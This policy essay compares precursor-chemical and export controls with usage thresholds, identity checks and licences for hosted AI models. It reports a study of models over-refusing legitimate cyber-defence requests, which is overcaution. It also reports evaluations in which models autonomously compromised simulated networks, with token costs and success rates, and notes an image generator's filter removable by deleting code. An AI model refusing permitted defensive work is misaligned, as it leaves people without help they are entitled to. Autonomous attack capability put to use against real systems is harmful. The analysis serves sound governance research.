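# Quantity Limits, Declared Purposes and Licences as Controls on Access to Dangerous AI Capabilities

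## The three controls and why they are proposed for AI

Governments use quantity limits, declared purposes and licences to control dual-use goods, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. Pseudoephedrine, for example, clears a blocked nose but is also a key ingredient of home-made methamphetamine. Chemicals like this, which have ordinary uses but can be made into drugs, explosives or chemical weapons, are called precursors. Most people who buy precursors mean no harm, so instead of banning them, governments often limit how much a person may buy, ask what the purchase is for, or require a licence. In the last few years, researchers and AI companies have proposed similar controls for AI models, because a capable model can help attackers as readily as it helps defenders.

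Buying black powder in the United States can involve all three controls. Black powder is the old form of gunpowder, still used in muzzle-loading rifles, and buying it generally requires a federal explosives licence or permit. According to *Black Powder*, current guidance from the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), a buyer needs neither if the powder is commercially made, weighs no more than 50 pounds, and is intended only for sporting, recreational or cultural use in antique firearms or devices. ATF requires no form from the buyer, but the dealer must be satisfied that the exemption applies. Someone who wants the powder for fireworks needs a licence or permit for any amount.

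The 50-pound limit is a quantity threshold, an amount above which a seller must refuse, record or report a sale, or ask for a licence. The hobby is a declared purpose, the buyer's own statement of what the goods are for. The licence lets a buyer who accepts more checking get larger amounts and use them for other purposes. In writing about AI, such a level of permission is usually called an access tier. The cap also partly makes up for the weakness of relying on the buyer's word, because a dealer who believes a false story about a flintlock has still handed over no more than 50 pounds.

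Governments apply versions of these controls to drug precursors, ingredients of explosives, chemicals listed under the Chemical Weapons Convention, radioactive sources, and dual-use exports. The United States has included AI chips going to China in its dual-use export controls since October 2022.

### Stopping a sale and recording it

A control can stop a transaction, or it can leave a record that helps an investigator afterwards. Many controls do both, but the black powder rule limits sales without identifying buyers. The dealer must record the date, brand and size of an exempt sale, but the record should not contain the buyer's name. Police could not learn from the dealer's book who bought the powder, and a second dealer could not learn that the same customer had bought 50 pounds elsewhere that morning.

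The Home Office's *Supplying explosives precursors and poisons* explains that customers in Britain may buy "reportable" substances with no licence or business justification, but that the seller must report anything suspicious within 24 hours. Warning signs include an unusual amount and a customer who does not want to say what the product is for. The seller must also report suspicious attempts to buy. Members of the public need a licence for more tightly regulated substances, such as hydrogen peroxide above a concentration of 12%. The Home Office's *Licensing for home users of poisons and explosive precursors* describes checks on the applicant's criminal record and health, and automatic refusal where a safer product would do for the stated use. When a licence holder buys a substance, the seller checks the volume against the licence conditions and writes the sale on the back of the licence.

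Electronic sales logs for pseudoephedrine combine them too. *Drug Control* (2013), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, explains that these systems link the log books of different shops, which lets them block purchases over the legal limit and helps police find drug labs and prosecute the people who run them. The Washington State Department of Health's *Washington State Methamphetamine Precursor Electronic Tracking System* describes an override that lets a shop assistant who reasonably fears bodily harm ignore the alert and complete the sale. The system then doesn't prevent the purchase, but it can still help investigators.

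A US National Academies committee advising on explosives treats restricting access and gathering information as separate objectives in *Assessing Possible Control Strategies* (2018), along with keeping the burden on legitimate commerce and use low. Its options, set out in *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), differ mainly in how they combine the first two objectives. A ban works by stopping sales. A licence may require a background check and proof of need before any sale. A registry requires only the buyer's signature and proof of identity, so it is useful mostly for the record it creates, and perhaps because buyers know that the record exists.

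### Hosted models and downloaded weights

All three controls require a seller who can refuse or limit a sale. Whether an AI model has such a seller depends on how people access it.

Most of the strongest models are hosted services. The model runs on computers that the company owns or rents, and users with an account send requests through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which connects a customer's own software to the model. The company meters this traffic in tokens, units of text roughly the length of a short word or part of one. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it charged $10 per million tokens sent to the model and $50 per million tokens returned, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. A company that hosts its model has a running total of each account's use and the text of each request, and it can close the account.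 It can also carry out a know-your-customer (KYC) check before serving customers, verifying who they are and sometimes what business they are in.

The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training produced, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. The developer then can't close a user's account or measure how much the model is used. Built-in safeguards are also weak protection, because the user controls the software around the model. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) notes that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Anderljung and Hazell's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* points out that a developer can't take back a release, even if severe harm follows. They call the hosted arrangement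 "structured access", and most of the controls they discuss depend on it.

Very large models are a partial exception because they need more computing power than most people own. Somebody who has downloaded one may still have to rent machines, and the company that rents them out is a seller. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes tying large-scale computing to verified identities, declared project purposes and auditable records. This would cover people who train or run large models but do little about a small model on a laptop.

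Some of these controls already exist in part for hosted models. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which argues for giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers get, notes that providers already set rate limits, or caps on use over a period, for less trusted users. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes releasing modest teaching models openly and adding registration, identity checks and monitoring as capability rises. Its stated reasons cover both functions of the older controls: someone identifiable should answer for the use, the use should be recorded, and somebody should be able to step in. Asking about purpose takes more deliberate effort, because AI companies sell almost entirely online, and the National Academies committee found that online sellers of chemicals often have no information about intended use and no chance to talk to the customer.

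### The same request from a defender and an attacker

Unlike a chemical supplier, an AI company has the text of what the customer wants done, and companies use it to filter out dangerous requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 passes certain cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests to a less capable model. But the text often does not show whether a request is dangerous. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced an access programme for security work, gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer about to fix the flaws or from someone planning to exploit them.

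*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) makes the same point with a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Both a vaccine researcher and someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system might ask it. A filter that checks only the wording must treat them alike. Refusing turns away the researcher (an over-refusal), while answering also helps the other person (an under-refusal). Making the filter more resistant to trick prompts would not help, since neither person needs one.

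*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how large the first error can be. It studied 2,390 requests that student teams made to AI models while defending live systems in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which professionals play the attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive and watered-down answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening, the work of closing off weak points. All three models dated from 2024, so the percentages are no guide to current systems. The data also include no requests from attackers, so they don't show how many harmful requests the same models would have fulfilled.

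Explaining a request did not help students get an answer. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the defending team or the competition, against 11.6% of those that did not. Students may have explained themselves mostly when a request already sounded alarming, which would account for part of the gap. Campbell and colleagues therefore reworded requests to remove the explanation, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. That suggests the explanation caused some of the refusals, but the test seems to have started from requests the models had already refused, and a model will sometimes answer a request on a second try. There is reason to distrust such explanations, because attackers also claim to be security researchers and can easily make up a sentence in a chat window.

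Wybitul proposes getting the context from sources that are harder to fake, such as an identity check, an institutional affiliation or a government certificate. The AI system would refuse requests in the grey zone by default, and users could unlock particular categories of knowledge by completing the verification for each. The lighter identity checks would mainly provide an audit trail and a deterrent, so they would serve more to record use than to stop it. OpenAI's current programme for security professionals also asks for identification and a professional use case, though *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that this is not expected to prevent all misuse.

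Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, would give less weight to the user's identity or aims and base decisions on the technical substance of a request. They score it on how much it contributes to an attack, how much harm the attack could do, how technically complex it is, how useful the answer is to defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for such things. This would surely improve on crude topic bans, and they disagree with Wybitul less than it seems, since both distrust what users say about themselves. But when a defender and an attacker need exactly the same technical help, a content-based policy can only help both or refuse both. It can make that choice sensibly, but telling the two apart takes information from outside the request.

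### The misuse chain and the misuse-use tradeoff

Whether to collect that information, or restrict access at all, depends on what else could prevent the harm. Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into stages, which they call the misuse chain. Someone first obtains the necessary capabilities, from AI and elsewhere. The misuse then causes harm by some route, and others respond. With automated phishing, a provider can limit access to the model at the start of the chain, an email service can filter the messages in the middle, and the police can prosecute at the end.

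Limits on quantity, purpose and access all act mainly at the early stages of misuse, where Anderljung and Hazell expect measures to be bluntest because nobody yet knows what the person will do. A spam filter, by contrast, can examine the message itself. They therefore generally prefer to intervene later, and they note that criminal law mostly does so. An early measure can also make later measures more effective without blocking anything, for instance by ensuring that investigators with a warrant can trace a text to the account that produced it. Anderljung and Hazell call this amending the misuse, and it corresponds closely to the recording function of a chemical register.

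Nearly every restriction also hinders some good uses, which is the misuse-use tradeoff. They propose judging it by multiplying two ratios:

Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

Multiplying the formula's terms gives the harm a restriction prevents divided by the legitimate value it destroys, so a result above 1 favours the restriction. The paper's text inverts the targetedness ratio at one point, but the formula fits the rest of the argument, in which a higher figure is better.

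Suppose, for illustration, that there is one misuse for every 10,000 legitimate uses, and that a misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. The value ratio is then 0.1. A filter that blocks 90% of misuses and 1% of legitimate uses has a targetedness ratio of 90, so the product of the two ratios is 9. If the same filter blocked 12.2% of legitimate uses, the rate in the student competition, the product would fall to about 0.74 and the filter would do more harm than good. A licence is meant to lower that false-alarm rate by letting verified users through. A quantity threshold set above what ordinary users need is meant to do the same, but it works only if misuse takes more volume than legitimate work does.

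The formula is hard to apply to rare and catastrophic misuse because nobody has good figures for the number of attempts or the average harm. Averages also hide how unevenly the burden falls. Wybitul estimates that even a clumsy rule requiring verification for every query about pathogens would add friction to only 0.85% of queries, but a virologist could face that friction for most of the working day.

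Anderljung and Hazell add three conditions to the arithmetic. They think a restriction on capabilities is warranted where measures later in the chain are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and the restriction can be targeted. *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), a revision of the paper for the journal *AI & Society*, keeps these conditions. It is less clear whether all three must be met. The abstracts of both versions join them with "and", while the authors' summary for general readers asks for "some or all". A blunt control on a very dangerous capability would meet the looser test because the potential harm is high, but it would fail the stricter one because it is not targeted.

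Their example of toxin prediction comes close to meeting all three. In 2021 two researchers showed that a drug-discovery model could list more than 40,000 toxic molecules within hours, some of them predicted to be deadlier than known nerve agents. Defence after an attack would be difficult and punishment would come too late, so Anderljung and Hazell favour offering such models only as hosted services. The service would withhold compounds above a set toxicity, admit researchers working on countermeasures through an approval process, and log who generated what. They still expect controls outside AI to matter more, such as screening by companies that synthesise chemicals to order, because a predicted toxin has to be made before it can do harm.

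## How quantity thresholds work for chemicals and exports

Chemical and export laws set quantity thresholds in very different ways, and the number alone is a poor guide to how strict a rule is. A limit of nine grams per person per month, for example, would be quite different from a limit of nine grams per packet. Strictness also depends on the period the threshold covers, whose purchases are counted together, and what happens to someone who exceeds it.

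The table compares five designs, with one example of each. Its legal figures come from general knowledge of the laws and were not checked against the texts in force in December 2026, so anyone relying on one should look it up.

| Design and example | Limit | Period | What counts towards it | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail limit: pseudoephedrine in the US | 3.6 grams and 9 grams | One day and 30 days | One person's purchases | The sale or purchase is illegal |
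| Wholesale threshold: acetone in the US | 150 kilograms | Calendar month | One customer's orders from one supplier | The supplier must identify the customer and keep a record |
| Concentration limit: hydrogen peroxide in the EU | 12% by weight | None | Each product separately | The public may not buy it, or needs a licence |
| Declaration threshold: Schedule 3 chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention | 30 tonnes | Calendar year | One plant's production of one chemical | The government must declare the plant |
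| Value limit: small exports from the US | Set item by item, for example $5,000 | Each order, with a yearly cap | One recipient's orders of the same type of item | The exporter needs a licence or another exception |

### Limits on shoppers and wholesale customers

The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 set the American limits on pseudoephedrine. A shop may not sell one customer more than 3.6 grams a day, however many separate sales it makes, and a buyer may not purchase more than 9 grams at retail in 30 days from all shops combined. Someone who bought the full daily allowance would reach the 30-day limit on the third day. Both limits apply to the weight of the drug itself, excluding the salt it is bound to and the filler in the tablet, so they are the same for every brand and pack size.

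The Act sets a very low threshold for recording a sale and a much higher one for stopping it. Buyers show photo identification and sign a log book for nearly every purchase, the main exception being a single packet with no more than 60 milligrams. A shop can enforce the daily limit from its own log book, but it can't tell whether a customer has reached 9 grams unless it also knows what other shops have sold, which is why states adopted the linked electronic logs that GAO described.

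Wholesale trade needs a different design, because a paint factory may legitimately need far more solvent than a household. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) lists chemicals used to make drugs, and most of them have a threshold that applies to the total over a calendar month. For acetone sold inside the country, the threshold is 50 gallons, or 150 kilograms. Two orders of 100 kilograms in the same month together exceed it and count as a "regulated transaction". The supplier must then identify the customer, keep a record for two years, and tell the DEA if the quantity is extraordinary or the method of payment or delivery is unusual.

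The factory can still buy as much acetone as it likes. The threshold only determines which transactions are large enough to require paperwork. For acetone exports, the threshold is ten times higher, at 500 gallons. Some listed chemicals, including iodine and red phosphorus, have no threshold, so the rules cover transactions of any size.

The wholesale rule adds up only the transactions between one supplier and one customer. It is cheap to run because suppliers can calculate the total from their own invoices, without a central database. However, no supplier sees a customer's total across all suppliers.

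### Limits on strength, tonnage and value

The EU's rules on explosives precursors mostly limit concentration rather than quantity. According to the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025), Regulation 2019/1148 aims to limit the public's access to these chemicals and to have suspicious transactions reported throughout the supply chain. A member of the public may buy hydrogen peroxide up to 12% by weight and sulphuric acid up to 15%. Above those concentrations, a country may ban sales to the public or license them, but it may not license hydrogen peroxide above 35% or sulphuric acid above 40%. The public may buy chlorates and perchlorates up to 40%, and no country may license anything stronger.

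Countries have chosen differently. According to the European Commission's list, France, Italy and Poland have prohibitions, Sweden licenses four substances and Portugal licenses one. The Commission was still evaluating the regulation in November 2025, after a public consultation that closed that June.

A concentration limit does not cap the total a customer can buy over time, so ten bottles of weak peroxide are as lawful as one. Quantity still matters for the duty to report, because the regulation lists amounts and combinations that are unusual for legitimate use among the grounds for suspicion. A shop assistant therefore has to judge what is unusual, whereas the pseudoephedrine law sets a specific amount. But the concentration is printed on the label, so a shop can apply the limit without knowing anything about the customer or other shops.

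The Chemical Weapons Convention sets quantity thresholds for declaring and inspecting chemical plants. Its Schedule 3 lists chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that is now used to make plastics. A government must declare any plant that made more than 30 tonnes of one of these chemicals in the previous calendar year, or that expects to in the next. The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, may inspect a site once its declared plants together produce more than 200 tonnes. Schedule 2, which covers chemicals with fewer civil uses, has declaration thresholds of one kilogram, 100 kilograms or one tonne, depending on the chemical. These apply to processing and consumption as well as production, and they cover the previous three years instead of one. Inspections begin at ten times those amounts.

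Exceeding these thresholds is lawful and, for a large chemical company, routine. The treaty caps quantities only for Schedule 1, which lists warfare agents and a few closely related chemicals. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, and only for permitted purposes such as medical research or testing protective equipment.

American export rules measure quantity by dollar value. An exception for shipments of limited value lets exporters send some controlled goods to many countries without a licence. The limit depends on the item's entry in the control list. If the limit is $5,000, each order must stay within it, and a year's orders for the same recipient must stay within twelve times that, or $60,000. Exporters may not split a larger order to make it fit. The exception does not cover the many sensitive items whose entries list no value limit.

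A limit based on monetary value is easy for customs officers to check, and it lets one rule cover pumps, sensors and electronics, which have no other unit in common. But price may have little to do with danger. If the price of a controlled component halves, the same limit lets through twice as many.

### When a threshold can work alone

A quantity threshold must meet a fairly demanding condition to prevent misuse without the help of a licence, a question about purpose or a shop assistant who notices suspicious purchases.

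Let *h* be the smallest amount that would allow the harm, and let *T* be the threshold. A buyer who stays within the threshold can get as much as *T*, so *T* must be smaller than *h*. Now let *q* be the amount that nearly all legitimate buyers stay within, where "nearly all" means whatever share the government is willing to leave undisturbed, perhaps 99%. To leave them undisturbed, *T* must be at least *q*. Together:

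*q* ≤ *T* < *h*

A suitable threshold exists only if the smallest harmful amount, *h*, is larger than *q*, the amount that covers nearly all legitimate purchases. The threshold, *q* and *h* must all cover the same period and the same set of sellers. Even if a threshold meets the condition on paper, buyers can evade it by buying in small lots if nobody adds the lots together.

Suppose that 1,000 people buy a substance for legitimate purposes each month. Of these, 990 buy ten units or fewer, and the other ten buy between 11 and 40. If causing harm takes 100 units, the threshold is easy to set. A threshold of 40 units affects no legitimate buyer and limits an attacker to less than half of what the harm requires. A threshold of ten units affects 1% of legitimate buyers and limits an attacker to a tenth of the required amount. The government can accept a little more inconvenience in exchange for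 a wider margin of safety.

If the harm takes only four units, no threshold works well. A limit of ten still affects only 1% of legitimate buyers, but it lets an attacker buy two and a half times the harmful amount. To prevent that, the government must lower the limit to three, which affects 60% of legitimate buyers. If the attacker cannot split the purchase, both the ten-unit limit in the first case and the three-unit limit in the second catch every misuse. But the ratio in Anderljung and Hazell's formula, the share of misuses caught divided by the share of legitimate uses caught, falls from 100 to less than 2.

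In a middle case, the harm takes 20 units. A threshold of 15 stops the attacker and catches only some of the ten largest buyers, few enough for an official to check one by one. A licence fits this case best. If 600 of every 1,000 buyers had to apply, the threshold would do little to separate good buyers from bad, and separating them would depend almost entirely on the licence.

The pseudoephedrine limit seems to meet the condition well for legitimate users. An adult who took the maximum dose on the American label, 240 milligrams of the usual salt a day, would use about 6 grams of the drug itself in 30 days. The 9-gram limit therefore covers one person who takes the full dose every day, but not a parent who buys for two such people. Whether it also prevents an illegal drug producer from getting enough depends on how many people's allowances the producer can collect.

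Concentration limits rest on the same condition, applied to strength instead of amount. A cleaner and a bomb-maker might want similar volumes of a chemical, so a volume limit would not separate them, but a concentration limit can if most household jobs work with a weak solution. The limit also restricts people with a legitimate need for the strong version, and some EU countries provide a licence for them.

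The wholesale and treaty thresholds do not meet the condition, and they do not need to. Almost every factory that crosses them is innocent, which is tolerable because the consequence is only a record, a declaration or an occasional inspection. These burden an honest company far less than a refusal would. The weakness of these thresholds is that smaller quantities go unrecorded. A 30-tonne declaration threshold is suitable for monitoring a country's chemical industry, but it would not detect one person working in a garage.

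### Small devices and substitute chemicals

The value of *h* depends on what the attacker is trying to do, although the condition treats it as fixed. The National Academies committee found that earlier research, and much American policy, had concentrated on bombs carried in vehicles, which need large charges. Bombs carried by a person need smaller charges, made up a substantial share of attacks in the United States and abroad, and can cause many casualties in a crowd. A threshold set for vehicle bombs may be far too high for these smaller devices, but one low enough for them will catch many more ordinary customers. The committee's first recommendation was that controls should cover both types of bomb.

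Target-shooting kits show how a rule based on large quantities can miss small ones. The customer mixes the kit's separate ingredients to make a target that explodes when hit. In 2018 no federal agency had explicit authority from Congress to oversee the sale of these kits. The Department of Homeland Security's chemical security rules applied only to sites holding more than the facility thresholds, so they could cover a large warehouse but not a customer who bought a kit from it. The National Academies committee noted that recent attacks in New York and New Jersey had shown that bombers could use such kits.

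Substitution is a more basic problem, because an attacker who can use another chemical can get around even a perfectly set threshold. The committee's example is Northern Ireland, where the authorities controlled individual chemicals and the Provisional IRA changed its tactics but kept up the damage it caused. The committee therefore judged that a proposed American scheme covering only ammonium nitrate could not adequately reduce the threat, and recommended strategies that cover several chemicals at once.

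The committee listed 28 chemicals and ranked them by three equally weighted criteria: whether a chemical suited large bombs, small ones or both; whether bombers had used it before; and whether it needed particular other chemicals to work. Ten went into the top group. The committee warned that any of the other 18 could become a priority if the threat changed, so the list would need regular review.

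A longer list closes off some substitutes, but it also covers more legitimate buyers, whose normal quantities differ. Separate thresholds for each chemical fail to flag a customer who buys modest amounts of several. The National Academies committee thought knowing about such combinations could matter a good deal for preventing bombings, but it could offer no guidance on how to detect them. Retailers would have to pool their records by customer as well as by product, which goes well beyond what any of the five designs requires.

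Even a complete list of precursors would leave out finished explosives. According to the committee, a substantial majority of explosives incidents in the United States involved commercial explosives, black powder, smokeless powder or pyrotechnic filler, perhaps because these are easy to get legally. The 50-pound exemption for black powder therefore applies to a material that controls on precursors would leave available.

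### The EU's proposed rules on drug precursors

The EU is trying to deal with substitution and quantity in the same law. The European Commission's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors*, proposed on 3 December 2025, would replace two regulations, one for trade inside the EU and one for trade with other countries. Its main target is "designer precursors", chemicals closely related to controlled ones but with no known legitimate use outside research and innovation. The EU currently lists substances one at a time, which the Commission considers too slow. Criminals can "tweak some molecules" and have a new precursor ready, often before officials can list the old one.

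In 2026, the EU was still listing precursors one by one. Its drugs agency, EUDA (2026), announced controls on nine more from 18 September, eight of them linked to four synthetic stimulants and one to amphetamine. The proposal would allow the EU to list whole groups of substances, each defined by a base molecule and a limited number of modifications to it.

For designer precursors, the proposal combines a ban with a quantity threshold. Companies and researchers could use small amounts for research and innovation after notifying the authorities, but would need a licence for larger amounts. The separation condition has a good chance of holding here, because the European Commission notes that legitimate research often needs only very small quantities, and somebody supplying the drug trade presumably needs much more. The Commission also considered a stricter option, which would have listed more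 substances and required a special licence for any amount. It expected this option to achieve largely the same results at a higher cost to authorities and businesses, so it kept the threshold. These forecasts come from an impact assessment, and nobody has yet tried either version.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) do not yet give the thresholds. They have one column for the maximum research quantity of each designer precursor and another for the quantity threshold of each chemical in Category 1, the most tightly controlled of the established precursors, but every entry in both columns is a dash. Without the numbers, we cannot tell how many laboratories would need a licence, or how much a dishonest laboratory could obtain by notification alone.

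The annexes also contain a less familiar kind of threshold, which each company would set for itself. An applicant for a licence must estimate how much of each substance it will trade or use each calendar year, and must ask for the licence to be updated if it later intends to exceed that estimate. One licence covers all of a company's premises in a member state, so purchases at different sites there count together. A perfume manufacturer and a small laboratory could have very different limits, each based on its own stated needs rather than a national average. A company could overstate its needs to give itself room. Officials would have to know the trade well enough to notice, although the document checks and inspection of premises that come before a first licence would give them some chance.

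A central electronic system would handle the licences and track quantities. The EU had about 4,000 active licences or registrations in 2023. The European Commission expects the simpler procedures to save €25.27 million a year overall.

The European Parliament's trade and civil liberties committees backed an amended version of the Commission's proposal by 85 votes to four, with six abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (4 November 2026). Their text would require suppliers of some higher-risk chemicals to register if they handle more than certain quantities. This seems to be the committees' own change, because the Commission's explanation of its proposal describes registration as a duty for companies trading with countries outside the EU. If the change is adopted, a supplier that sells only within the EU could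 also have to register because of the amount it handles. The committees also want online marketplaces to verify that sellers are authorised before their listings appear, and companies to report suspicious transactions in chemicals that are not yet on any list.

On 13 November, BILL's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors*, an entry in an automated tracker of legislation, listed the proposal as under negotiation between Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Albanian news site 24 Orë's *BE-ja shtrëngon kontrollet mbi kimikatet që prodhojnë drogë, ndalohen prekursorët ‘dizajner’* (2026) reported that negotiators had agreed on stricter rules on 7 December. Parliament and the Council would still have to adopt the agreement formally. According to BILL, most of the proposed rules would apply only three years after the regulation enters into force,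 so companies are unlikely to work under the new thresholds before about 2030.

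## Usage volume as a threshold for AI models

Choosing the unit is the hardest part of setting a usage threshold for a hosted AI model. Nine grams of pseudoephedrine are the same whoever buys them, but a million tokens could cover a day of programming, the translation of a few novels or part of an attack on a company's network.

A provider could count all the tokens an account uses, the money it spends, or the agents it runs at once. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using software tools. Or the provider could count only the requests that a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, marks as dangerous.

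| What the provider counts | Misuse it could catch | Misuse it would miss | Legitimate users it would burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | Bulk work, such as searching a large body of code for flaws | A short series of dangerous questions | Software teams and companies that process many documents |
| Spending | The same bulk work, while prices hold steady | Attacks that have become cheap | The same users, especially on the most expensive models |
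| Agents running at once | Fast campaigns against many targets | An attacker who runs one agent for longer | Research groups and companies that run tasks in parallel |
| Flagged requests | Repeated dangerous requests, even from a small account | Requests that the classifier does not recognise | Security researchers, biologists and chemists |

### Choosing what to count

Tokens are the easiest unit of usage to count. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already meter them for every request, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty ways to govern AI models in use. The records separate the tokens a customer sends from those the model returns, and usually also show how many were used for reasoning and how many were reused from an earlier request. A threshold would have to specify which of these count. If repeated tokens count, long but ordinary tasks register as very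 heavy use, because an agent usually sends its working history back to the model at every step. An agent with a history of 50,000 tokens sends 10 million over 200 steps, nearly all of them repeats.

Measuring usage by spending gives more weight to stronger models, because they generally cost more per token. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. But a dollar limit loosens whenever prices fall, as the American value limits on exports do.

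A cap on simultaneous agents limits speed more than quantity. An attacker limited to ten agents can still do the work of a hundred by taking ten times as long. The delay could give a software company time to fix a flaw, but the cap would slow defenders too. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of Anthropic's Mythos models by the research organisation Epoch AI, points out that many defenders can often search for software flaws in parallel.

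Counting flagged requests most closely resembles the pseudoephedrine law, under which only purchases of one drug count toward the limit. A software team could use billions of tokens without approaching the limit. But the count would be only as accurate as the classifier that flags the requests, and the burden would shift from heavy users to people in particular professions. The provider would also need to keep some record of earlier requests. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets some approved customers opt out of having their content retained. A provider could keep a running total after deleting the text, but nobody could then check whether the flags were right.

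### The limits providers already apply

AI companies already limit usage volume. Ansari collected the limits from the providers' documentation in May 2026. OpenAI has a free tier and five paid ones, which customers reach after paying $5, $50, $100, $250 and $1,000. Anthropic's lowest tier allows 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, while its fourth allows 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens a minute. When a customer exceeds a limit, the service returns an error, and the customer's software waits and tries again.

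Ansari lists billing, abuse prevention and the allocation of computing capacity as the purposes of these limits. Abuse prevention here presumably means basic measures, such as stopping a new account from flooding the service or running up a large bill on a stolen card. The tiers are poorly suited to controlling dangerous use because they give larger allowances to customers who have paid more, whereas a chemical licence gives a buyer a larger allowance in return for more checking. A customer who intends harm can qualify for OpenAI's highest tier with $1,000.

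A per-minute limit also allows heavy use over a month. At 30,000 input tokens a minute, a customer on Anthropic's lowest tier could send about 43 million tokens a day and 1.3 billion in 30 days, if no other limit applied. Ansari still sees potential in rate-limiting systems, because a regulator could have providers change a quota without building anything new. But Ansari also assessed rate limits against different kinds of adversary, and found them adequate in only two of the six cases where they applied and partly adequate in the other four.

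Providers can also tighten access for particular people without using volume. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A customer's payment history is a poor indicator of that risk.

### What a cyberattack costs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published useful figures on how much computing a cyberattack takes. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test in which Anthropic's restricted model attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimated that the attack would take people 20 hours. The model had a budget of 100 million tokens for each attempt. It completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared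 with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Results were still improving when the tokens ran out. This supports a token threshold, since a much lower cap would probably have prevented some of the three successes. A hundred million tokens is also far more than anyone uses by chatting. At GPT-6 Astra's list price, that many tokens would cost $1,000 if all were input and $5,000 if all were output, before any discount for repeated text.

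Later models needed less usage to make the same progress. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported AISI results in which the newest models completed significantly more of the same attack than older ones with the same number of tokens. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found a similar change on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than its predecessor's even at the same assumed price per token, so the saving came from the model's efficiency. The model still failed most of the medium and hard challenges.

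By December 2026 the figures had changed a great deal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

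The $50 figure is for the fastest run, not the average, and a setup error gave the model a head start. No security team was watching the network, and active defenders might stop such an attack or make it cost several times as much. AISI had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, but that matters less here because a volume threshold is supposed to help when safeguards fail. Even if a defended network cost ten times as much to attack, the bill would be $500, half of what a customer must pay to reach OpenAI's top tier.

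Some hacking does require heavy use of a model. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* describes a search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos Preview made 1,000 runs for under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let a remote attacker crash a machine repeatedly. A provider could easily notice a new account that spent $20,000 on such a search. But each run cost less than $20 on average, and an attacker who needs only one useful flaw could get lucky and stop early, while a defender who wants to find and fix every flaw has to keep going.

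Epoch AI's review explains why it is hard to put a general price on finding flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, which turn known flaws into working attacks, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was unclear because spending on the search had risen sharply at the same time. Anthropic had offered defenders up to $100 million in credits. Serious recorded flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but Epoch AI could not separate the effect of the better model from that of the extra money.

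The users spending this much on AI for security work were defenders, so a cap on the volume of such work would have restricted them first.

### Heavy use by software teams and researchers

Legitimate users outside security can easily spend more than $50. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a single run testing a model on a benchmark of unfamiliar games cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the setup. The cheapest run cost nearly 350 times as much as the quickest break-in at Zero Energy.

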